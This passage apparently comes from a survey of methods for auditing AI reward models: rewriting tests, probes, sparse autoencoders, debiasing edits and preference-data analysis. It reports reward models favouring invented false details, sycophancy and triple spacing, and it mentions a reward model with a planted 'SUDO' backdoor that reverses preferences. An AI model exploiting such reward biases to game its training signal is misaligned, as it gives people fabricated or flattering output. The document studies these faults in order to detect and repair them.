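Working topic by topic can reveal preferences that hold for only one kind of prompt. In a preliminary check of seven formatting features, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text on a broad mixture of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

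### Testing the candidates on new data

In a search through hundreds of candidates, some will look good by chance, so Wang and colleagues tested the shortlisted ones on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies. They corrected the significance tests for the number of attributes, then removed duplicates and anything that people would not consider a fault. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics.

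They retested the 17 candidates on new prompts. For each candidate, they took the median of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it and multiplied it by 17, the number of candidates. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would give 2 × 0.0002 × 17 = 0.0068, which is below their threshold of 0.01. Using the median prevents one unusual rewriter from producing a positive result by itself. A candidate had to pass for both the reward model and the judge, and 10 of the 17 did.

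The other seven may include real biases that were too weak to pass the stricter test. But all seven had passed an earlier corrected test, so auditors who stopped after that test would have reported 17 biases instead of 10.

The candidates included ending a reply about code with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, opening a political answer by declaring objectivity, and describing the mistakes that get people caught when they do something unethical.

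### From a typo to triple spaces

The most surprising candidate came from questions about political events and figures. The language model that proposed attributes based this one on a typo in one of the sampled answers. The table shows how the candidate fared at each stage of the search.

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength R(A) | Judge's win rate J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
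| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from one word to the next | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces after each word instead of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The first guess was wrong, since typos lowered the reward, and the first variation did worse. The search presumably kept both because the judge strongly disfavoured them, and the search selects for that as well as for a high reward. The next variation changed the idea from typos to spacing, and the reward rose. A search that tested only its initial guesses would have dropped the idea.

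By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance that a person prefers the triple-spaced version, but the judge preferred it in 3% of pairs. Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on the other topics and found the same preference for most conversational prompts that called for plain text. This finding depends less on the rewriter than most findings do, because a short script could insert the spaces without changing any words.

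To test whether the rounds of variations helped in general, Wang and colleagues compared three searches with 320 candidates each. The search with the most rounds found the strongest and most varied biases, and the search without further rounds found the fewest. This ranking is tentative because they ran each search only once and only six topics produced results.

### Rewarding invented details

Another topic was questions about plausible events that never happened. For these, the search proposed adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, the assistant originally responded that it could not verify whether a video game update had enabled a certain feature. The rewrite added an invented denial from the game's developer.

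Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader pattern. Before looking at the test results, they wrote a more general attribute by hand, which was to give specific, subtly false details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, which corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the invented details 93% of the time. The judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs.

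The result matters for training because a policy can invent details on any subject. It is less clear what the reward model favours, since it may reward specific detail without detecting that the detail is false. The natural control would be true details of the same length, but a made-up event has none, so the experiment would have to be repeated with obscure real events.

### What the search misses

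Wang and colleagues tested the first step of their search, proposing attributes, by injecting biases into a reward model. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. For each attribute, they added a fixed amount b to the reward of every response that had it, and subtracted b from the same responses' scores in a second copy, which stood in for the judge. They added random noise to both sets of scores to imitate the effect of everything else in a response.

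The language model often proposed the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than b. How common the attribute was in the sampled responses mattered more. The language model did best when many responses had the attribute and many did not, and it seldom proposed attributes that were rare or nearly universal. Each estimate comes from only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense, because finding an attribute's effect requires comparing responses with and without it. Similarly, the empty sky behind aeroplanes was in too many pictures for SpRAy to separate them into their own group.

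Variations can introduce some attributes that are missing from the samples, as the triple spaces show. But a phrase that a policy discovers late in training may be very different from anything in the first set of responses. Conversely, Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because it would hardly ever produce such text. Triple spacing is probably one of these biases.

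The search found candidates in only 7 of the 20 topics and covered only one family of reward models. Wang and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for undesirable features that raise the reward, but had less success in early experiments.

### How many explanations survive a test

A language model can always give some explanation of why one response scored higher than another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such explanations pass a rewriting test. If the explanation is that the higher-scoring response answers the question more directly, a rewriter makes the lower-scoring response more direct, which should raise its reward, and the higher-scoring response less direct, which should lower its reward. An explanation passes only if both rewrites change the reward as predicted.

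He and colleagues used these tests to train an explainer. They first trained a small language model to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. They then sampled several explanations for each of 4,000 response pairs, tested them all, and trained the model to favour the ones that passed. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each pair. For the trained explainers, it gives the result for the best of three models.

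| Source of the explanation | FsfairX | Skywork-V2-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from fixed attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o, in its own words | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Explainer trained to imitate GPT-4o | 33.0% | 27.7% | 39.9% |
| Explainer also trained on test results | 48.4% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

The fixed attributes come from Jiang and colleagues, but the first row does not fairly measure their method. They rewrite a response along all 15 attributes and record what happens. Here, GPT-4o guessed three attributes for each pair. The low pass rate suggests that broad labels such as "clarity" are poor guesses.

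GPT-4o's explanations often described the two responses reasonably well. For FsfairX, a language model that saw only an explanation and the two responses could pick the higher-scoring response 75% of the time, but only 36% of the explanations passed both tests. With explanations from the fixed list, the model did about as well (74%), but only 21% of those explanations passed both tests. So an explanation can describe a real difference between two responses, and help identify the higher-scoring one, without naming anything that affects the reward model's score. An auditor would have to test the explanations to know which to believe.

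Many of the other 64% may have been vague or inapplicable explanations rather than false ones. If the edits had moved the rewards at random, about a quarter of the explanations would have failed in both directions, but 46% of GPT-4o's did. Before any rewriting, a language model checks that the feature is present in one response and weaker or absent in the other. Explanations that failed this check apparently count as failures, because the published percentages fit a total of about 900 explanations, which is nearly all of them.

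The test is also easy to pass, because the result depends only on the direction of the change in reward. One explanation was that the reward model favours asking the user which type of wave they mean. Removing this question lowered the reward from 4.63 to 4.31. The explanation therefore passed, although the question accounts for very little of the almost 9-point difference between the paired responses.

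He and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could help repair the reward models. For each model, they looked at 50 pairs and kept the explanations that passed both tests where the model disagreed with human raters. For RM-Mistral-7B, these explanations covered six features, including padding, polished vocabulary, repeating the user's own context and adding precise-sounding confidence ranges. They then added these features to responses that people had rejected and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better response.

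Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. The gains over ordinary data were 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for the Skywork model.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Exhaustive search doesn't require a rewriter or a list of suspected features. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

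Two models from the same developer gave very different results. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to violent words and slurs. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to scraps of code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" or "blacks". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

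To compare the models with people, they used a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the website's visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Out of more than 7,000 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th and the models ranked it around 6,600th. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

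The search also found that common words tended to score higher. This is partly because common words tend to be more positive. After controlling for this, word frequency still raised the score significantly in two of the ten models when the question was about the "best" thing, and in eight when it was about the "worst". Christian and colleagues think the effect comes from the language models the reward models are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) followed this up by running the exhaustive search on reward models trained in controlled experiments.

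There are too many possible longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to choose which tokens to swap. In one model, this search found a three-token answer consisting of "LIFE", a full stop and the asterisks that mark bold text. It scored nearly 5 points more than "LOVE", one of the model's best single-token answers. Many of the other high-scoring answers were ungrammatical. They show errors in the reward, but a policy that starts from fluent text may never produce them. The single-token results have a similar limitation, since we cannot infer from a word's low score on its own how the model scores a paragraph that uses it.

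### When the rewrite changes something else

All rewriting methods depend on edits that change only one thing, and language models do most of the checks on those edits. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the rewriters added the attribute at least 92% of the time for 16 of the 17 candidates. GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the three rewriters, rated most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else.

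He and colleagues also report average ratings above 9 for their edits, but their published examples show some unintended changes. In the example about waves, the rewriter was supposed to add a question about the type of wave to a poor response. It replaced an irrelevant question about water on the moon with the new one, and the reward rose by 2.5 points. Part of that rise may come from removing the irrelevant question. In another example, the rewriter was supposed to add a reference to the source of the information, but it also corrected "system" to "systems".

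Wang and colleagues' method is vulnerable to the problem that the double rewrite was designed to solve. To save money, they only added attributes and compared each rewrite with the untouched original, so any reward for the rewriter's tidying would be credited to the attribute. They told the rewriters not to correct mistakes and used three of them to reduce the influence of any one rewriter's habits, but different language models may share habits. Several of the published originals are also one-line refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and adding almost any relevant sentence to these might raise the reward. The double rewrite would not fully solve this, because the second rewrite would remove the added sentence and the pair would still differ by it. A better control would be to add a different sentence of the same length, much like covering an irrelevant part of a picture.

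Fixed rules are an alternative to free rewriting. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues used simple substitutions to neutralise formatting, wordiness and stock phrases, and discarded any edit that differed too much from the original or changed the numbers in a mathematical answer. They acknowledge that these edits sometimes remove useful content or leave part of the targeted feature in place. Rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they suit surface features better than qualities such as tone.

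Another check is to score the same pairs with other reward models. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether a reward model favoured responses containing the keyword "AI", using pairs of similar responses to 1,000 prompts. The average reward was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it, and the version with the keyword scored higher 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models more often preferred the version without it. If the versions with the keyword had been better written, those models should have preferred them too. This check only detects faults that the other models don't share.

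### What the judge cannot see

The judge can also miss faults that it shares with the reward model. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reward model both overrate confident prose, J(A) will be above 0.5, and the search will treat the attribute as an improvement and discard it. Shared faults are quite likely, because language models learn from much of the same text and many reward models learn from preferences that other language models supplied. Image classifiers shared a fault of this kind when they relied on the carton watermark.

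Counting an attribute as a bias only if the judge disfavours it also misses attributes that don't affect quality. A harmless stock phrase that raises the reward is exploitable, and a policy may end up adding it to every response. But if the judge has no preference about the phrase, J(A) is about 0.5 and the phrase doesn't count as a bias. An auditor can catch such phrases by keeping every attribute with a high R(A) unless the judge clearly prefers it.

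Some of the 17 candidates are also debatable. One is adding short explanations of technical terms in brackets, and another is suggesting a mental health professional to someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Wang and colleagues publish examples in which these additions are clumsy or out of place, but in other conversations they could be helpful. Human raters could settle such cases with little effort, because they would have to read pairs for only these 17 candidates instead of all 320 in each topic.

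## Looking inside language reward models with probes and sparse autoencoders

Rewriting a response shows how the reward changes, but not what happens inside the reward model. Auditors who have the model's weights can also read its activations, mostly with linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe measures a concept the auditor has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into thousands of features that someone names afterwards.

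### How a probe measures one concept

Let h be the list of activations at a response's last token. The simplest probe compares responses that show a concept with responses that lack it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use the difference between the two averages:

p = (average h with the concept − average h without it), scaled to length 1

The amount of the concept in a response is p · h. The reward is usually r = w · h + b, where w holds the weights of the reward head, the model's final linear layer. The part of the reward that comes from direction p is therefore

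contribution of p = (p · h)(p · w)

Suppose p = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for length, w = (2, 1) and b = 0. Response A has h = (7, 1) and response B has h = (7, −4).

| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Amount of length, p · h | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution of length | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Reward without it | 5 | 8 | −3 |

The model prefers A by 5 points. Length supplies 8 points of that difference, and everything else favours B by 3. To remove the direction, Fein and colleagues replace h with

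h − α(p · h)p

where α = 1 removes it completely. With a linear head, this has the same effect as leaving h alone and changing the weights to w − α(p · w)p. Anders and colleagues reset the band-aid direction to its average in clean pictures instead of to zero. At a reward model's last layer this choice makes no difference, because it adds the same constant to every reward.

The probe is similar to the concept vector in TCAV, but is computed from two averages instead of a trained classifier. Both require someone to name the concept and collect examples. The TCAV score, the share of responses whose reward rises along the concept vector, would be useless at this layer. Moving h along p changes the reward at the same rate, p · w, for every response, so the score would always be 0% or 100%. The contribution formula gives the size of the effect instead.

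Like the probes for the lens rim in the study by Rane and colleagues, a probe for length can pick up a correlated concept, such as detail.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up the reward

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In its basic form,

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, and the second pushes most of the feature activations zᵢ to zero. If dᵢ is the column of W₂ for feature i, and the autoencoder reads the last layer, the reward becomes

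r = Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · (h − ĥ) + constant

Each feature contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction and the reward head. The second term is the part of the reward that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid that leftover term by building a new reward model around the autoencoder. They cut a language model off at its middle layer and train the reward head directly on the autoencoder's features, so that r = Σ zᵢwᵢ. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 activations per layer, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The breakdown is exact, but only for this new model. An auditor usually has to examine an existing reward model, often with an autoencoder at an earlier layer. Because the later layers are not linear, the auditor has to measure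 a feature's effect by setting it to zero and rerunning the rest of the model, or estimate the effect with gradients.

Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can be trained without choosing a concept first. Its features are named afterwards, usually by a language model that reads the passages where each one is active, and these names can be misleading. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) show a feature that responds to the double asterisks around bold text. GPT-4o-mini described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". An auditor who read only this label might think the reward model was judging content.

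### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested probes on five reward models. Four were recent, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. A language model attempted each problem many times, and for each they kept one wrong answer and one correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average). The model then lengthened the correct answer to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

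| Reward model | Short correct answer: before | After | Long correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they were similar in length, but it scored long answers higher. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and these models ended up with the opposite bias, scoring long answers lower even when they were correct. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change was not statistically significant. Some of the original gap may be justified, because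 the language model that lengthened the answers was small and may have added mistakes.

To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. After the researchers removed the direction, the average drop was close to zero. The models had also preferred the confident version of a wrong answer to the hedged version. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version of a wrong answer in 0.7% of pairs before the removal and in 60.2% after it.

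The probe and this test used the same sentence, so a large effect is unsurprising. The effect was smaller on ordinary responses from RewardBench 2. Where the edit changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty and the previously preferred one 2.4.

The method was less reliable for position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in a list of options. On multiple-choice questions, it greatly reduced the DeBERTa model's bias but left Skywork-Llama-8B's almost unchanged.

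These edits reduced general accuracy only slightly. Removing the length direction lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest loss among the newer models was 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues consider a loss of less than 5 points acceptable, which is a loose standard because only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The benefits were also small in a more realistic test. When each reward model chose the best of 64 sampled answers to mathematics questions, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the newer models, reward and length were almost uncorrelated among the sampled answers even before the edit. A bias that is large in specially written pairs may therefore have little effect on selection, at least until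 a policy learns to produce such text.

### Agreement with the user and familiar style

Fein and colleagues were less successful with sycophancy, which they define narrowly as favouring an answer because the user suggested it. They took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

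Removing the direction for agreement reduced the models' agreement with wrong suggestions in many cases, but also made them ignore correct suggestions more often. On a set of exam questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On mathematics questions, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose.

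This is largely because the researchers built a probe that separates agreement from disagreement whether or not the user is right. Removing the probe's direction therefore removes agreement with users who are right as well as those who are wrong.

Fein and colleagues argue that sycophancy is also harder to represent as a single direction. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to detect each bias in the activations, removed the direction it found, and trained another. If one direction holds all the information about a bias, the second classifier should do no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509. In the smallest Skywork model it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, so more than one direction must encode length there. For sycophancy, even the first classifier did poorly, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77.

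However, the length classifiers separated long answers from short ones, while the sycophancy classifiers separated agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one, which requires knowing the correct answer. The comparable task for length would be to separate padding from useful detail. The result suggests that the activations do not clearly distinguish good agreement from bad, but agreement itself may be as easy to locate as length.

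The other bias that Fein and colleagues call complex is a preference for the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.37. In all five reward models, the strongest positive correlation was with the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

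Good responses may be more probable under that language model, so a correlation does not show that the reward models respond to style. The evidence that style is complex is also weak. After the researchers removed one direction, the AUC for style fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 in all five models, not far above the 0.52 to 0.56 for hedging.

### Editing features, neurons and weights

Sun and colleagues used autoencoders to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They scored each feature by dividing its average change in activation between the two versions by the variability of that change across pairs, then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero.

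They tested the edit on six reward models with RM-Bench. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has richer formatting, and fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the correct answer does. Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected when a model loses a useful shortcut. Comparisons in which both answers have the same formatting are a better guide to damage, and accuracy on those fell by 1.0 point.

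The same feature can serve different purposes in different reward models, even when they share a base model. Sun and colleagues found ten features in a Skywork model and removed the same ten from Tulu, another reward model built on Llama. Tulu's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but it fell by 10 points on comparisons where both responses had the same formatting.

As an alternative, they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer. This reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, and they concluded that sparse features are necessary. But the subtraction removes the same amount from every response, including plain ones with no formatting to remove, whereas the projection Fein and colleagues used removes only what each response contains. The subtraction apparently reversed the bias in the Skywork model, where accuracy fell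 from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy comparisons and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard ones.

The autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on the base language model, reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Formatting can be detected in those layers, but the later layers differ more from the base model, probably because of reward training. A search with such autoencoders could miss whatever that training added in the later layers.

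Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit neurons with a method called CIRM. They count five surface features, such as exclamation marks and words copied from the prompt, and find the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with each count. They then hold those neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values.

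CIRM had small effects on RM-Bench. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6% in one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% in the other. Accuracy on easy comparisons changed by about half a point. In the second model, subtracting a penalty for length raised the hard score to 59.6% but lowered the easy score by 6 points. CIRM avoids most of this trade-off, largely because it changes little. Language models trained on the edited reward models' preferences did better on most measures of quality.

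Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the reward head. They train an autoencoder-like network in which certain features have to represent attributes from a list, such as length and confidence. For each attribute, they find the direction C in which the activations vary with that feature, and change the weights to

w − λ((w · C)/(C · C))C

With λ = 1, this is the same as removing a probe direction. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the rewards. It then applies the highest-ranked edits. Neither step requires data on which responses people preferred.

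Across five reward models, the version that combines several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, and by 18.0 and 6.9 points on two other tests that focus on biases. These scores don't measure how much accuracy falls on ordinary comparisons, although the method limits that loss by choosing λ so that accuracy on a validation set falls by no more than a fixed amount. The ranking could also select the wrong attribute. If longer answers are better in the new dataset, the reward should vary with length, and the method might remove a correct preference.

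### A repair can move the problem

These accuracy figures all come from fixed sets of responses, but a policy trained on an edited reward will write new ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

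Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from one bias to another, much like the Whac-A-Mole effect in image classifiers. A length penalty may also discourage hedges directly, because they add words.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. In the proof, the reward model, the edit and the test responses stay the same, and only the policy that training starts from changes. The test score is identical in every case, but some policies improve while others get worse. The researchers therefore recommend testing a repair with best-of-N selection or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

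### Detecting preferences that flip

Some edits reverse a reward model's preference between two responses without changing what the responses mean. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes three ways to cause these reversals. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrases the words the reward is most sensitive to until the preference flips. In the second, the researchers add a warning to the better response and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe. The third uses a reward model with a planted backdoor that reverses its preferences when the prompt contains the word "SUDO".

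The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise altered pairs from the differences in activation between the two responses. On paraphrases of a safety dataset, it was 50.9% accurate with a Skywork model's raw activations and 94.6% with autoencoder features. The autoencoder computes its features from the raw activations, so it adds no information, but the researchers averaged both over all the tokens in a response. A feature that is strongly active on a few tokens can still be detectable after averaging, while the same signal may be lost in the averaged raw activations.

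The 94.6% may not measure how well the features detect instability. Only the altered responses were GPT-4o paraphrases, so the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording. Paraphrases that left the preference unchanged would be a better comparison group.

Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the alterations. One method suppresses the features whose activations the alterations raise most. The researchers chose its settings to balance repairing altered preferences against damaging ordinary ones. In the Skywork-Llama model, suppression restored 29.5% of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.4%. In a Skywork-Qwen model, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. Suppression worked best against the backdoor, where it restored 95.1% of preferences with almost no damage to ordinary ones.

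A second method uses all the features to train a small correction to the reward. In the Skywork-Llama model, it restored 81.3% of the preferences that the added sentences had reversed, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrasing. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed about the same. Both methods need examples of the alteration, so an auditor has to know what to look for.

### Searching without a suspect

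The editing methods also start from a known bias. Fein and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Shinoda and colleagues all chose which biases to remove, and BiasReducer selects from a list. An autoencoder could in principle reveal an unknown bias, because its dictionary may contain a feature that nobody thought to test.

In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with about 32,000 features per layer. They used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the reward, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their effects directly. Some of the results were plausible faults. The model penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know", and it rewarded responses that told users they were right and apologised for a mistake.

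These phrases also moved the reward in the expected direction on new prompts. But removing the features often accounted for only part of the change, perhaps because several features had the same effect. The search covered only the 2,000 response pairs with the largest differences in reward, out of about 155,000. The researchers did not expect the method to work well as an unsupervised search across a large dataset. They also had not compared it with reading high-scoring responses and testing whatever stood out, which takes less work.

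Wang and colleagues, whose rewriting search found the preference for triple spaces, had little success with autoencoders. Neither result rules out better searches, since both were early efforts. So far, though, there is much stronger evidence that these tools can handle a named bias than that they can find an unknown one.

Autoencoders may be more useful for checking rewrites. If an auditor shortens a response and the reward falls, comparing the active features before and after can show that the edit also removed a full stop or a polite phrase. This would help with the main weakness of counterfactual pairs, but only for changes that the autoencoder represents.

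### When features seem to track reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that a result that looks unsupervised can easily mislead. They chose 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed these texts. Features that separated the two groups might represent good reasoning.

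The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for compact, distant groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. When they kept only the features that distinguished the groups and plotted the solutions in two dimensions, it rose to 0.79.

Choosing features because they separate two groups, then measuring the separation on the same data, almost guarantees a high score. The researchers therefore ran several controls. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases, with no access to activations, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. Using only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed, and whether it contained a boxed final answer gave an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary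 text did not separate the groups at all.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. The controls clearly undermine the claim that the features track reasoning, but completeness may not be the whole explanation. Removing the answer and structure cues from the text lowered the word-counting classifier's cross-validated AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83, so the groups must also differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because of the subject or difficulty of the problems.

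The same controls would be useful for auditing a reward model. If a classifier that only counts words separates high-reward from low-reward responses as well as a set of features does, the features' names are weak evidence of what the model rewards.

### Grouping responses by what raised their reward

The plot by Nagilla and colleagues resembles the output of SpRAy, but the researchers started from two groups they had already defined and took the activations from a language model instead of a reward model. SteerRM, CIRM and BiasReducer look for the directions, features or neurons associated with a chosen attribute, and they don't group responses by the reward model's reasons for scoring them either.

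The earlier idea of clustering response pairs by what each activation adds to the difference in reward would come closer to SpRAy. Autoencoder features could take the place of the activations. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, feature i contributes

cᵢ = (zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B))(w · dᵢ)

to the difference in reward. Because the features have names, the largest entries would suggest what the pairs in a cluster have in common.

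This would require an autoencoder that fits the reward model's last layer, but autoencoders trained on base models fit the later layers poorly. The auditor would also need to cluster the same pairs by their wording alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the equivalent check by clustering the horse photographs directly, and found that the groups disappeared.

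## What preference data teach a reward model

Rewriting tests, probes and autoencoders all examine a reward model after training. An auditor can also search the training data for patterns in people's choices before anyone trains a reward model, but needs further tests to establish which patterns a model uses.

### Finding patterns in people's choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) search preference data without starting from a list of suspected attributes. They use an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each pair of responses, they subtract one list from the other, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, and about four are active for any given pair. A feature is positive if the first response shows more of the corresponding attribute and negative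 if the second does.

A language model then reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what sets the responses apart. To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to people's choices:

P(first response chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

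Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the feature's association with the choice after controlling for length. The table gives some results as changes in win rate, which is how often people choose a response.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
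| | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| | Gives practical steps instead of abstract advice | +17 | 15% |

Some preference datasets conflict with each other. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, voted against refusals, while the raters for HH-RLHF rejected responses that complied with harmful requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and the resulting reward model may follow either preference.

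The sustainability result points to a possible shortcut that few people would have thought to test. About 75% of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic itself, even when a user asks about it.

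The features capture much of what a reward model can learn from these datasets. Alone, they predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They also matched many of the reasons raters wrote down. A language model judged that at least one of the four active features agreed with the rater's reason in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs. The figure was 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random, so some matches must be loose. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, and their method would probably miss preferences that depend on whether an answer is right.

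### Changing the labels

The strongest evidence that one of these patterns affects reward models comes from an experiment on refusals in LMArena's data. In many pairs, one response refused a harmful request, the other complied, and people chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained a new reward model.

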